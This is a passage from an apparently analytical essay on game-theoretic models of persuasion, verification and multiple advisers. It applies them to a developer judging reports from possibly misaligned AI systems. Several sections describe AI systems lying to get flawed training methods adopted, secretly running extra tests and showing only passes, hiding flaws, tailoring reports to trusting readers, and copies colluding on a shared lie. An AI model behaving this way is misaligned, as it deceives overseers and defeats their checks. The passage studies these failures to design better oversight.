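When his evidence points to "bad", the proposal is in fact bad with probability 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. By saying "accept" anyway he gains 1, unless a check exposes him, in which case he loses that gain and pays 4. On average he gets

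1 − *v* × 0.95 × (1 + 4)

which is negative once *v* exceeds about 21%. He will then say "accept" only when his evidence is favourable, as an aligned speaker does. The principal's posterior after "accept" is 0.79 whatever the value of *c*, so she no longer needs to know which kind of speaker she has. Checking cannot raise the posterior of the unchecked reports any further, because 0.79 is as far as the evidence goes.

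These checks are valuable mainly because they deter lies. At *c* = 0.8, the principal gains an average of 0.08 per proposal by following unchecked advice and 0.21 with the checks, before subtracting their cost. She investigates only about 7% of all proposals, so she is better off with the checks even if each investigation costs her 1.9 times as much as accepting a bad proposal.

But once speakers report honestly, she has less reason to check. Only 21% of "accept" reports then concern bad proposals, so a check saves her 0.21 on average. If it costs more than that, she will be tempted to skip it, and speakers who expect this will lie again. Suppose a check costs 0.3 and she cannot commit to a checking rate. In equilibrium she still checks 21% of "accept" reports, but misaligned speakers lie 37% of the time when their evidence is unfavourable. She does better if she can fix the rate in advance,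 such as by paying an outside agency for a set number of investigations.

The timing of her checks also matters. If she checks only after acting, a liar keeps his gain even when she catches him, and she has to check 26% of reports to deter him.

### When penalties silence honest speakers

The investigation shows whether the proposal was good, not whether the speaker believed it was. An honest speaker who says "accept" is wrong about 21% of the time, and he is penalized whenever a check exposes his mistake. With a penalty of 4 and checks on 21% of reports (the match with his error rate is a coincidence), he loses 0.17 on average each time he says "accept".

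Whether an honest speaker still speaks depends on how much he cares about the decision. Let his *stake* be what he gains when the principal accepts a good proposal and loses when she accepts a bad one. A stake of 1 means he gains as much when she accepts a good proposal as the misaligned speaker gains when she accepts any proposal. For various penalties, the table gives the lowest checking rate that deters lies and the stake below which an honest speaker with favourable evidence prefers to stay silent.

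| Penalty | Share of "accept" reports to check | Honest speaker's average penalty per "accept" | Stake below which he stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 21% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Large penalties with few checks save the principal money but are somewhat harder on honest speakers. The greater danger is a penalty larger than deterrence requires, because it deters honest speakers before misaligned ones. If she checks 21% of reports and raises the penalty above about 15, even an honest speaker with a stake of 1 stops saying "accept". A misaligned speaker with favourable evidence keeps saying it until the penalty reaches about 22, because he gains from every acceptance, while the honest speaker gains only from good ones.

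Weaker evidence makes the problem much worse. If *q* is 0.8, an honest "accept" is wrong 37% of the time, and with a penalty of 4 the speaker needs a stake of about 0.95 to risk saying it. An expert on hard questions who cares about his client may still decide that a favourable opinion isn't worth the risk. The principal can avoid this if she can inspect the speaker's evidence, such as a test log, and penalise him only for misreporting it.

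### Penalties and checks in the laboratory

Boudreau varied the penalty for lying and the chance of verification in experiments with undergraduates. The students had 60 seconds for each of 24 math problems with two possible answers. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank. In the treatment groups, one student, the endorser, saw the correct answer and told the others which one to choose, truthfully or not. In one condition, the endorser earned 50 cents for each student who answered correctly. In the rest, he earned 50 cents for each student who answered wrongly, and everyone knew it, but he faced either a penalty for lying or a chance of verification.

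| Condition | Students | Average earnings per problem | Less able students | More able students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No endorser | 66 | $0.13 | $0.07 | $0.25 |
| Common interests | 62 | $0.42 | $0.36 | $0.42 |
| $15 penalty | 68 | $0.39 | $0.36 | $0.43 |
| $5 penalty | 39 | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| $1 penalty | 141 | $0.17 | $0.13 | $0.23 |
| 100% verification | 74 | $0.39 | $0.43 | $0.42 |
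| 90% verification | 33 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.27 |
| 70% verification | 83 | $0.16 | $0.18 | $0.15 |
| 50% verification | 31 | $0.23 | $0.26 | $0.25 |
| 30% verification | 85 | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.15 |

A $15 penalty or guaranteed verification helped almost as much as common interests. The weaker versions helped little, and none of them helped the more able students significantly.

The endorser's payoffs explain why a $5 penalty was too small. With eleven students listening, he gained $5.50 if all of them were wrong and lost $5.50 if all were right. Only a penalty above $11 would have made telling the truth his better choice whatever the others did. In the 2008 coin-toss experiment, a $1 penalty was enough to make participants trust the report, but that reporter had one listener and 50 cents to gain. The penalty therefore has to increase with the number of people who will act on the report.

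When Boudreau caught a lie, she fined the endorser $2 and announced the correct answer instead. With a 90% chance of verification, the statement the students heard was correct at least 90% of the time, even if the endorser always lied. A student who followed it would have averaged at least $0.40 per problem, but the students averaged $0.25. They seem to have reacted to the endorser's motive and overlooked how rarely his lies could reach them.

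Earnings do not rise steadily with the penalty or the chance of verification. The smallest groups had only about three endorsers each, so the differences among the weaker conditions may reflect who happened to be chosen. In another experiment, Boudreau combined a penalty with a chance of verification. Adding one measure made no difference when the other already worked well, but two weak measures helped students more together than separately.

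### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could in principle lose his licence, but the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them only as a formality. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take the measurements.

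*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, half of them randomly assigned to a different arrangement. For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

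Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The treatment reduced the rate of false reports by 80%. Plants in the treatment group then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports across the two groups, they still found more truthful reporting under the new incentives. This is strong evidence that the old reports were false because of the incentives, not because the auditors were incompetent.

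The trial cannot show how much the checks contributed, because treated plants received all the changes together. An auditor whom the plant can't dismiss has less reason to please it, even if nobody repeats his readings. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further. The regulator could also have someone else measure the same thing for a modest price, which many principals can't do. For example, a later inspection can't establish whether a recovered patient needed her operation.

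### Costs of speaking

A speaker may also show that he is serious by making a visible sacrifice, such as crossing the country to testify. This shows how much he wants to be heard, but the principal still has to work out why. Suppose she listens only to speakers who pay a fee. A misaligned speaker in the running case will pay up to 1 for an acceptance, whatever his evidence. An honest speaker with favourable evidence and a stake of 1 expects to gain only 0.59 from acceptance, because the proposal may turn out to be bad. A fee between 0.59 and 1 therefore keeps out the honest speaker and admits the misaligned one. A fee can do the reverse only if honest speakers care much more about the decision, with a stake above 1.7.

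A cost that depends on the truth is more useful. Suppose the speaker must promise to pay an amount *w* if the principal accepts the proposal and it turns out badly. He expects to pay 0.21*w* if his evidence is favourable and 0.95*w* if it is unfavourable. If *w* is between 1.05 and 4.9, a misaligned speaker makes the promise only when his evidence is favourable. An honest speaker with a stake of 1 is willing to promise up to 2.9. With a warranty of 2, for example, both speakers still make the promise when their evidence is favourable, and the misaligned speaker no longer lies. This works only if the principal eventually learns how the proposal turned out and can make the speaker pay.

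Apparent effort is a poor signal when the speaker can produce it easily. A long, careful report may show that a human expert took the question seriously, but an AI system can produce one in minutes whether or not the work behind it was sound.

### Evidence the speaker can withhold

Grossman and Milgrom argued that if the principal knows the speaker holds evidence, the principal can infer bad news from silence. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) lists two well-known reasons why this argument can fail: uncertainty about what the speaker could disclose, which Dye first studied in 1985, and costs of disclosure.

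The first of these can be calculated for the earlier example, in which the news is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the speaker has evidence with probability *e* and cannot prove it when he has none. He discloses his news if it is better than what the principal would infer from silence. Her estimate after silence must allow both for speakers with nothing to show and for speakers with something to hide, and works out at

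√(1 − *e*) / (1 + √(1 − *e*))

If *e* is 0.75, the estimate after silence is 1/3. Half of the silent speakers have no evidence, and their news averages 1/2. The other half are hiding news below 1/3, which averages 1/6. If *e* is 0.5, the estimate is 0.41, so silence is barely a bad sign. If *e* is 0.99, the estimate falls to 0.09. A speaker who can plausibly claim to have no records can hide a good deal of bad news, because listeners can't tell them from speakers who really have no records.

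The effect is similar when disclosure is burdensome. If the speaker is certain to have evidence but showing it reduces his payoff by 0.1, he stays silent whenever his news is below 0.2. In both cases, the remedy has to be set up in advance. A developer can treat a missing log as bad news if every test is logged automatically, but not if the AI system decides what to record.

### Language models with some claims that can be checked

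Real reports usually mix claims that someone could check with claims that nobody can. *Verification Required* tests how language models handle this mixture in a game called MixTalk. The sender sees a profile of a job applicant, a medical insurance claim or a used car, with 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable, and writes a message to the receiver. Each claim lowers the sender's score, and each check lowers the receiver's. The receiver can run only a few checks and tries to estimate the whole profile accurately. The sender wants the receiver to overrate some attributes but is penalized if a check exposes a false claim. Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 games for each pairing at each profile size.

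Models that did well as senders tended to do badly as receivers. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the best senders but the second-worst receiver, while Gemini-3-Flash-Preview was the best receiver but one of the two weakest senders. Kimi's false claims about checkable facts helped it when the profiles were short, but receivers caught these claims more often when the profiles were long.

With the short profiles, the receivers' accuracy scores ranged only from 0.83 to 0.86, but their checking costs ranged from 0.28 to 1.03. GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate as the others but finished far behind because its checking costs exceeded the value of its accuracy. The researchers then told another model, Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning, how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim. With the long profiles, its checking costs fell by almost 19% without a loss of accuracy.

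Receivers were also surprisingly unsuspicious when a sender left out an attribute. The researchers measured how far below average receivers placed the omitted attributes. With the short profiles, this measure was between 0.03 and 0.10, so receivers mostly assumed that an omitted attribute was close to average. That may be partly reasonable, since a sender might omit an attribute to save the cost of the claim, but it gives senders good reason to leave out bad news.

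In a further test, the researchers changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When they removed all checks and costs, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth of anything the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped inventing and left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver judged best under this rule and worst without checks. One pair is a small sample, and the sender's interests came from its instructions, as in the other games with language models. Still, the result is a warning that adding fact-checking to AI reports may make false statements rarer but omissions more common.

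### A speaker bound to a rule

Commitment goes further than any of these measures because the speaker cannot depart from his rule once he knows the facts. The standard example, from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. If the prosecutor could say what he liked, the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone.

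Suppose instead that he commits to an investigation and to reporting its result. He chooses one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability 30/60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants although she knows only 30% are guilty. Her reasoning is correct, and every report she heard was truthful.

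The judge gains nothing from this. She convicts 30 innocent people, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone. Commitment makes the prosecutor credible, but he uses that credibility only for his own benefit. A principal should therefore ask who chose the test. If the judge could choose the investigation, she would choose one that separates the guilty from the innocent.

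A prosecutor's unreliable commitment need not help or hurt the judge. Suppose the prosecutor's office follows its rule only 80% of the time and otherwise accuses the defendant whatever the evidence. To stay persuasive, the prosecutor must choose a stricter rule, which incriminates 20 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30. The judge still convicts 60% of defendants and still gains nothing. If the office follows its rule less than 57% of the time, no rule is strict enough to persuade the judge, and she ignores the accusations. This is the same threshold as for *c* in the running case when the evidence is proof.

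A speaker can get a similar result without a public commitment if he decides in private what to find out. In Escudé's model, once the speaker can prove news better than the prior, he does not deceive the principal in equilibrium. He influences her by remaining ignorant of facts that might hurt his case. Escudé finds that she does best when the speaker can prove conclusive findings but can only assert weaker ones. He then has to investigate fully, because partial evidence would not persuade her. In the running case, if conclusive tests were available and free, she would accept exactly the 30% of proposals that are good.

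### When the principal sees only how often each message is sent

The principal often has trouble telling whether a speaker is following his rule. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, assume that the principal can see only how often the speaker sends each message. For example, employers may know what share of a university's students get an A without knowing how it grades them. They would easily notice if the university gave everyone an A, but not if it gave the right number of A's to the wrong students. Lin and Liu call a rule credible if the speaker cannot gain by departing from it while sending each message just as often.

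All three speakers in the table have the prosecutor's numbers, with 30 good cases in every 100 and a principal who accepts a case if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. Each speaker promises to pass all the good cases and 30 of the bad ones. The undetectable departure is to fail all 30 good cases and pass 60 bad ones, because the principal still sees 60 passes. The payoffs for the school and the car seller come from Lin and Liu.

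| Speaker | What he gains from each case | Total if he keeps his promise | Total after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 1 for any conviction | 60 | 60 |
| School | 2 for placing an able student, 1 for placing a weak one | 90 | 60 |
| Car seller | 2 for any sale, 1 for keeping a good car, 0 for keeping a bad one | 120 | 150 |

The school has reason to keep its promise, and the prosecutor has no reason to break his. The car seller would swap bad cars for good ones, because he gets the same price and keeps the good cars. Buyers know this, so no rule he announces can credibly tell them anything useful. Lin and Liu prove more generally that a rule is credible only if the speaker couldn't raise his total payoff by reshuffling cases among messages, given how the principal responds. In a yes-or-no decision where both parties gain more from acceptance as quality rises, letting the principal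 see how often each message is sent is as good for the speaker as full commitment.

The prosecutor's credibility is fragile because it depends on his being exactly indifferent between convicting the guilty and the innocent. If he earned slightly more from convicting the innocent, perhaps because their cases were quicker, he would prosecute them instead of the guilty, and the judge would have to ignore him. The frequency of passes is also meaningful only over many cases and when the principal knows roughly how many are good. In a small batch, an unusual number of passes may be chance.

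A credible rule can still be useless to the principal, as the prosecutor's is to the judge. The principal does better if she can set how often the expert gives each report. If employers could limit the school to 30 passes per 100 students, the school would give them all to able students, whose placements are worth more to it, and the employers would gain from every hire.

### Is a fixed AI model a committed speaker?

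Once a developer stops training a model, its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, stay the same. The developer can ask it the same question a thousand times and count how often it gives each answer. Unlike a prosecutor, the model can't change its rule for answering once she has come to trust it.

But a principal who relies on commitment also has to know the rule, and she can learn only part of it by counting answers. In the running case, an aligned system answers "accept" for 34% of proposals and a misaligned one for all of them, so she could distinguish them after a few dozen reports. A misaligned system that accepted 34% of proposals, but the wrong ones, would pass the same test. A system that merely tends to give favourable reports would gain nothing by choosing the wrong ones. But a system that aims to get flawed methods adopted is in the car seller's position, and its answer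 frequencies are no evidence of honesty.

To learn the rest of the rule, the developer needs cases that she knows the answers to and that the model cannot tell from real ones, as in Chen and colleagues' tests. Even a fixed rule can depend on what the prompt reveals about the reader, so a model with fixed weights may still adapt its reports to a trusting audience. When the developer trains a new version, her measurements of the old one no longer apply.

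An AI system that runs its own experiments may also be able to choose which results to report. Suppose the developer requires one test of a training method, and the test gives the right result 90% of the time. A pass raises her estimate of the probability that the method is good from 0.3 to 0.79. If the system could secretly run ten independent tests and show her one pass, a bad method would produce at least one pass 65% of the time, so her estimate should rise only to 0.40.

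*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a speaker who commits to one public experiment but can run more in private and hide the results. If the principal knows exactly how many more he can run, he remains just as credible, because he can prove he has hidden nothing by showing her that many results. If she doesn't know, the outcome depends on what he could still gain. The prosecutor can keep the full benefit of commitment, because an incriminating result already gets him a conviction and no further evidence could rescue his case after an exonerating one. A speaker whose first result earns only a partial success, such as a small pilot instead of full adoption, has reason to keep testing and show only the results that help him. He loses part of the benefit of commitment if the principal is uncertain enough about how many tests he can run. A developer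 can remove much of this uncertainty by recording every run herself, or by limiting the computing time so that she knows how many runs were possible.

A public record of accuracy may also replace commitment. *Persuasion for the long run* considers a speaker who advises a series of principals, each of whom sees a record of his past accuracy. If the record shows only coarse summary statistics, like an average rating on a website, his wish to protect it can lead him to make the same reports he would make under full commitment. A model that thousands of people consult could have such a record, but only for questions whose answers somebody eventually learns.

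## Compare the reports of several interested speakers

A principal who can neither check a report nor penalise a false one can still ask someone else. Suppose that in the running case she puts *c*, the chance that a speaker is aligned, at 0.6, and *q*, the chance that its evidence is right, at 0.9. A good proposal then leads to "accept" with probability 0.94 and a bad one with probability 0.46. One "accept" raises her posterior from 0.3 to about 0.47, so she rejects. If another speaker also says "accept", and his motives and errors are both independent of the first speaker's, her posterior becomes

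(0.3 × 0.94²) / (0.3 × 0.94² + 0.7 × 0.46²) ≈ 0.64

and she accepts. If the other speaker is an exact copy, who would have said the same thing in every case, her posterior stays at 0.47. A patient is in this position if her second opinion comes from a colleague who read only the first surgeon's letter.

### What the speakers have in common

Most pairs of speakers fall between these extremes. Two surgeons at the same clinic may have the same financial interest but examine the patient separately, while surgeons at rival clinics may rely on the same scan. The table shows the principal's posterior when every speaker she asks says "accept".

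| Speakers who all say "accept" | Independent motives and evidence | Same evidence, independent motives | Same motives, independent evidence | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Speakers who all have the same motives never persuade the listener, however many there are. Misaligned speakers all say "accept" whatever they find. Ten aligned speakers, each running a separate test that is right 90% of the time, would probably produce at least one "reject" even for a good proposal. If all ten say "accept", she therefore has reason to suspect their motives. Speakers who share evidence but not motives can persuade her, but they can raise her confidence only to 0.79, the limit set by the evidence itself.

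A second speaker is most useful when they differ from the first in whatever the listener doubts most. A developer who has one AI model repeat an experiment ten times gets independent evidence from speakers with the same motives. If she instead gives one test log to models from several developers, she gets reports on the same evidence from speakers whose motives are closer to independent. The second approach works better here because she doubts the motives more than the evidence. If *c* were 0.95 and *q* only 0.6, two speakers with independent evidence would bring her confidence to 0.45, while two with independent motives would bring it only to 0.39.

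She may not know how closely two speakers are connected. Suppose the second has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first and is otherwise independent. Two "accept" reports then bring her probability that the proposal is good to 0.54. She can still act on them as long as the chance of a copy is below about 75%. But if accepting a bad proposal loses her one and a half times what accepting a good one gains, that limit falls to 18%.

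She learns more when speakers disagree than when they agree. In the running case, only aligned speakers say "reject", so one "accept" and one "reject" from independent speakers leave her probability at 0.09, and it takes five "accept" reports to outweigh a single "reject". She therefore needs to know how many speakers were asked, because two favourable opinions are weak evidence if somebody collected six and forwarded only those two.

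### What a rival adds

Now suppose the second speaker, if misaligned, always says "reject" instead. His "accept" is then a statement against interest, so if both speakers say "accept", her posterior is 0.89 instead of 0.64. If each says what he is suspected of wanting to say, the reports cancel out and her posterior returns to 0.3.

If the principal accepts only when both speakers say "accept", she gains an average of 0.133 per proposal, compared with 0.117 from two speakers who lean towards acceptance. Consulting the sceptic alone would gain her 0.12, so a principal who would otherwise reject does better with one sceptic than with two such speakers.

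Competing speakers can help a decision maker more when they have evidence to show. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, as is commonly believed. They find that a sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties want and what facts are at issue may not need competition, because she can draw the right conclusion when they withhold information. An unsophisticated decision maker needs help, but competition reliably provides it only in some settings, such as when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

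The earlier disclosure example, with news between 0 and 1, shows why. A naive principal assumes 0.5 when she hears nothing. A speaker who wants a high estimate will show her only news above 0.5, so she never learns the bad news. If a rival who wants a low estimate has the same evidence, he will show her everything below 0.5. Between them they tell her everything, so she does not have to infer anything from silence. If both speakers wanted a high estimate, she would learn no more than she would from one. Gentzkow and Kamenica state Milgrom and Roberts's condition as requiring that some speaker want the truth known, whatever it is.

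The rival who gains from showing the news must also have the evidence to prove it. If each rival has evidence only 75% of the time, the principal learns the news 75% of the time. This is still better than the 50% she gets from a single speaker who wants a high estimate and has evidence equally often, even if she interprets his silence correctly. If that speaker could pay his rival to keep quiet, the benefit would disappear, because the naive principal would again hear only good news.

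### Two experts who can only talk

Without evidence, an expert can contradict his rival but cannot prove him wrong. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second expert to Sobel and Crawford's game. Both experts know the best share *ω* exactly, everyone knows both experts' biases, and they speak in public, one after the other.

If both experts want the principal to spend too much, she might try acting on the lower of their two figures. When one expert reports the truth, the other gains nothing by naming a higher figure, because she will ignore it, and loses by naming a lower one. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium if neither expert hears the other's report. But if they report publicly in turn, the first expert can exaggerate because he expects the second to agree. Suppose the best share to spend is 0.40 and the first expert says 0.42. The second also prefers 0.42 to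 0.40, so he repeats it.

Krishna and Morgan prove that when experts speak in sequence, no equilibrium reveals everything they know, provided that each expert must respond sensibly even to a report he didn't expect. When both experts are biased in the same direction, they find that the decision maker does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. In their example, with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, her expected loss is 0.0083 if she consults only the less biased expert and 0.0332 if she consults only the other. They describe an equilibrium in which both experts influence her decision, and its intervals imply an expected loss of 0.025, three times the loss from consulting the less biased expert alone. Even if neither expert knew about the other and she combined their separate reports, her loss would fall only to 0.0081.

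When two experts' biases point in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extremists, who reveal nothing separately or together. The two experts reveal *ω* completely over part of its range, even if neither would have revealed anything alone. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may reveal the whole truth.

The case for choosing experts with opposite biases is not settled. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and that the principal prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. In that model, she can benefit from committing to an "element of surprise", so the best choice of experts depends partly on whether she can commit in advance. Krishna and Morgan also assume that everyone knows the experts' biases,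 which was not true in Minozzi and Woon's experiment, where communication broke down.

The principal can usually control how she asks. If she questions the experts separately and neither learns what the other said, the second cannot simply copy the first's exaggeration. They could still agree beforehand to both say 0.42, for example, and the rule of taking the lower figure would then give them what they want.

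### Asking each expert about a different thing

An expert may be biased about one part of a question and not another. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, credit Battaglini (2002) with showing that a decision-maker can learn the answer to such a question by consulting experts about different parts of it.

Suppose a developer must decide how many computers and how many weeks of testing to give a project. Adviser A always wants too many computers but has no bias about testing, and adviser B always wants too much testing but has no bias about computers. The developer should ask A about testing and B about computers.

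The method also works when the biases overlap. Suppose A wants 10 more computers and 10 more weeks of testing than is best, and B wants 10 more computers but the right amount of testing. Each adviser's loss is the sum of the squared gaps between what he wants and what the developer chooses. The developer asks A for the best number of computers, and B for the best total of computers plus weeks. Once B's answer has fixed the total, A can only exchange computers for weeks. He wants to raise both by the same amount, so he has no reason to shift the balance and reports the number of computers truthfully. B also reports truthfully, because once A's answer has fixed the number of computers, B's total determines only the weeks of testing, about which he and the developer agree.

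Both advisers are biased, and neither could be trusted with the whole decision. The developer needs to know which way each adviser is biased, and the two biases need to differ in direction. If A and B both wanted only more computers, no way of dividing the question between them would remove the bias. The advisers also need to act separately, since both would gain by jointly overstating the number of computers.

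Both advisers must also know the right answer. If their knowledge is imperfect, dividing the question still avoids bias, but she gets only one opinion on each part, so she can't catch errors by comparing opinions.

### Experts who choose what to learn

In the models so far, the experts' information is fixed. In Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou's model, two experts with the same interests choose what to investigate. The principal sees which investigations they chose but not the results, which the experts report to her in private and may lie about.

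Their main result shows how the prosecutor from the previous section could do without commitment. Suppose two prosecutors, neither of whom can commit, both choose his investigation, which incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. They work from the same file, so they always get the same result. The judge convicts only if both report that the file incriminates the defendant. A prosecutor who lies about a file that clears a defendant gains nothing, because the judge still acquits, and one who lies about a file that incriminates a defendant loses a conviction. Neither can gain by lying alone, so both tell the truth.

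Atakan and colleagues call this cross-verification. If the two prosecutors disagree, the judge can acquit without working out which one lied, because neither wants an acquittal. Atakan and colleagues prove that a response to disagreement that is unwelcome to both experts always exists when the two have identical interests and choose the investigation that suits them best.

As before, the judge gains nothing, but other equilibria can benefit her. She could refuse to listen unless both prosecutors chose an investigation that separates the guilty from the innocent. They would then do so, because they prefer 30 convictions to none.

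Cross-verification requires experts who share evidence. If they investigated separately, honest reports would sometimes differ, so a disagreement would not prove that anyone had lied. But sharing evidence does not protect the principal if that evidence is wrong. If she has only two experts, she must therefore choose whether to guard mainly against lies or against mistakes. With three, she could give two of them the same evidence and have the third investigate separately.

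It also requires that the experts not lie together, which they could still do in equilibrium. Two copies of an AI model given the same file and instructions may both lie without communicating, because whatever leads one to lie will lead the other to lie too. Comparing their answers would then detect random errors but not a shared strategy.

### When each expert knows only part of the answer

Small errors need not ruin these results. Atakan and colleagues cite a finding by Ambrus and Lu (2014) that, if the range of possible truths is large enough, some equilibria come close to revealing everything as the experts' errors shrink towards zero. But small errors do make simple rules less reliable. Suppose two honest experts each err independently by 0.05, upwards or downwards with equal chance. The lower of their reports is then too low by 0.025 on average, and a principal who treats every disagreement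 as a lie will punish them half the time.

The damage is much greater when each expert has only one piece of the evidence. Cabau and Li (2023), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, consider a panel whose members each hold one item of evidence for or against an action. Every member is more cautious than the principal, by more than one item of evidence would justify. If none of them can prove what they hold, the principal learns nothing from the panel, however large it is.

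An expert's report matters only when the others are so evenly balanced that his decides the outcome. The principal is then close to indifferent, so an expert who is more cautious than the principal prefers not to act, even if his own evidence is favourable. He therefore reports unfavourable evidence whatever he has found, and so does everybody else on the panel. Adding members with the opposite bias does not help as long as nobody can prove anything. This result is much bleaker than Krishna and Morgan's, where opposed experts who knew everything were always worth consulting unless both were extremists.

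How much the principal learns depends heavily on what the experts can prove. If the cautious experts can prove unfavourable evidence but not favourable evidence, there is an equilibrium in which they reveal everything. Those with unfavourable evidence are glad to show it, so the principal can infer that the others found something favourable. If they can prove only favourable evidence, they hide it and the principal again learns nothing, a result that Cabau and Li credit to Wolinsky (2002).

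The argument also works in reverse for experts who are too eager to act. It applies to the search for flaws in a training method, where testers can prove that they found a flaw but not that there are none. If several AI systems each test one part of the method and all are inclined to favour adoption, they will want to hide any flaw they find. Systems inclined to find fault will want to report any flaw they can prove, so a lack of reports from them is evidence that the method is sound. A developer is therefore better off with overcautious testers, provided that she inspects every flaw they report.

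### Competition among misaligned AI systems

A developer may have no AI system whose interests match hers, but several whose interests differ from hers in different ways. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition among such systems serves a user as well as one aligned system would.

Let *u* be the user's payoff and *U*₁ to *U*ₙ the payoffs of *n* systems, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *m*, such that

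|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ + *m* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every possible truth. Some weighted mix of the systems' interests must therefore follow the user's own interests to within *ε*, apart from a constant. Nobody has to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of medical AI systems that gain when patients do well but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are two, and each gains an extra *k* when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of their payoffs is the patient's benefit plus *k*/2, whichever drug she prescribes, so their competing interests cancel, the condition holds and *ε* is 0. But if the patient may need no drug, both systems have an interest in the doctor prescribing something. Competition does not cancel this shared interest, and the best constant leaves *ε* at *k*/4.

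The systems commit in advance to rules for answering, and the user knows those rules. If an aligned system could tell her which action is best, her expected payoff in equilibrium is at most 2*ε* below what an aligned system would give her. If any one of the systems switched to telling her everything, she would choose the best action, whichever system it was. No system gains by switching in equilibrium, so the weighted average of their payoffs is at least as high as it would be if she knew everything. That average follows her own payoff to within *ε* in both situations, so she loses at most 2*ε*.

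Their two-system example is another trial. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is convicted and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is acquitted and nothing for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so the condition holds.

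If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on her prior alone. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, which leaves his reports just credible enough for the judge to acquit. The judge averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer. But a prosecutor who knows the defence lawyer's plan does better by revealing the truth, because every guilty defendant is then convicted instead of half of them. His average payoff doubles from 2/3 to 4/3, and the judge's rises to 2, the most she can get. Consulting both lawyers helps her only because each takes the other into account.

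Collina and colleagues also consider a user who tests the systems and then picks the best one. The 2*ε* limit then holds without the condition about what an aligned system could tell her. She may still do worse than the best action if no single system could have led her to it.

The condition also limits what the systems could gain by colluding. If it holds exactly and every weight is positive, they cannot all gain by hiding something, because the weighted sum of their payoffs is highest when the user is best informed. For all of them to gain, they must share an interest that the user does not have, like the interest in prescribing something. AI systems from different developers may share such an interest, for instance if training has made them all inclined to please.

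### How often a suitable mix exists

One hopeful argument is that developers try to serve the user's interests and err in different directions, so their errors average out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many systems would be enough if each were right on average and their errors were independent. For a decision with two actions and two possible truths, about 1,000 systems would give a 95% chance that *ε* is at most 0.05. Fewer might be enough, but Collina and colleagues name only six providers as examples, and providers that train on similar data are unlikely to make independent errors.

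The researchers tested whether good mixes exist in practice by having GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt stood in for the human user, and 100 rewordings of it stood in for misaligned systems. The best weighted mix had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single system. In a similar test with film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average rating, the reduction was between 71% and 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. In a test with survey answers from real people and nine language models, the best mix again came closer to individual respondents' answers than any single model did.

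These results show that a mix can be much closer to a person than any of its parts. But the "human" in the ethics test was the same model with different instructions, and rewording one prompt produces only mild misalignment. In the film test, a plain average of the systems did worse than the best single system, which suggests that their errors tended in the same direction and so did not simply cancel.

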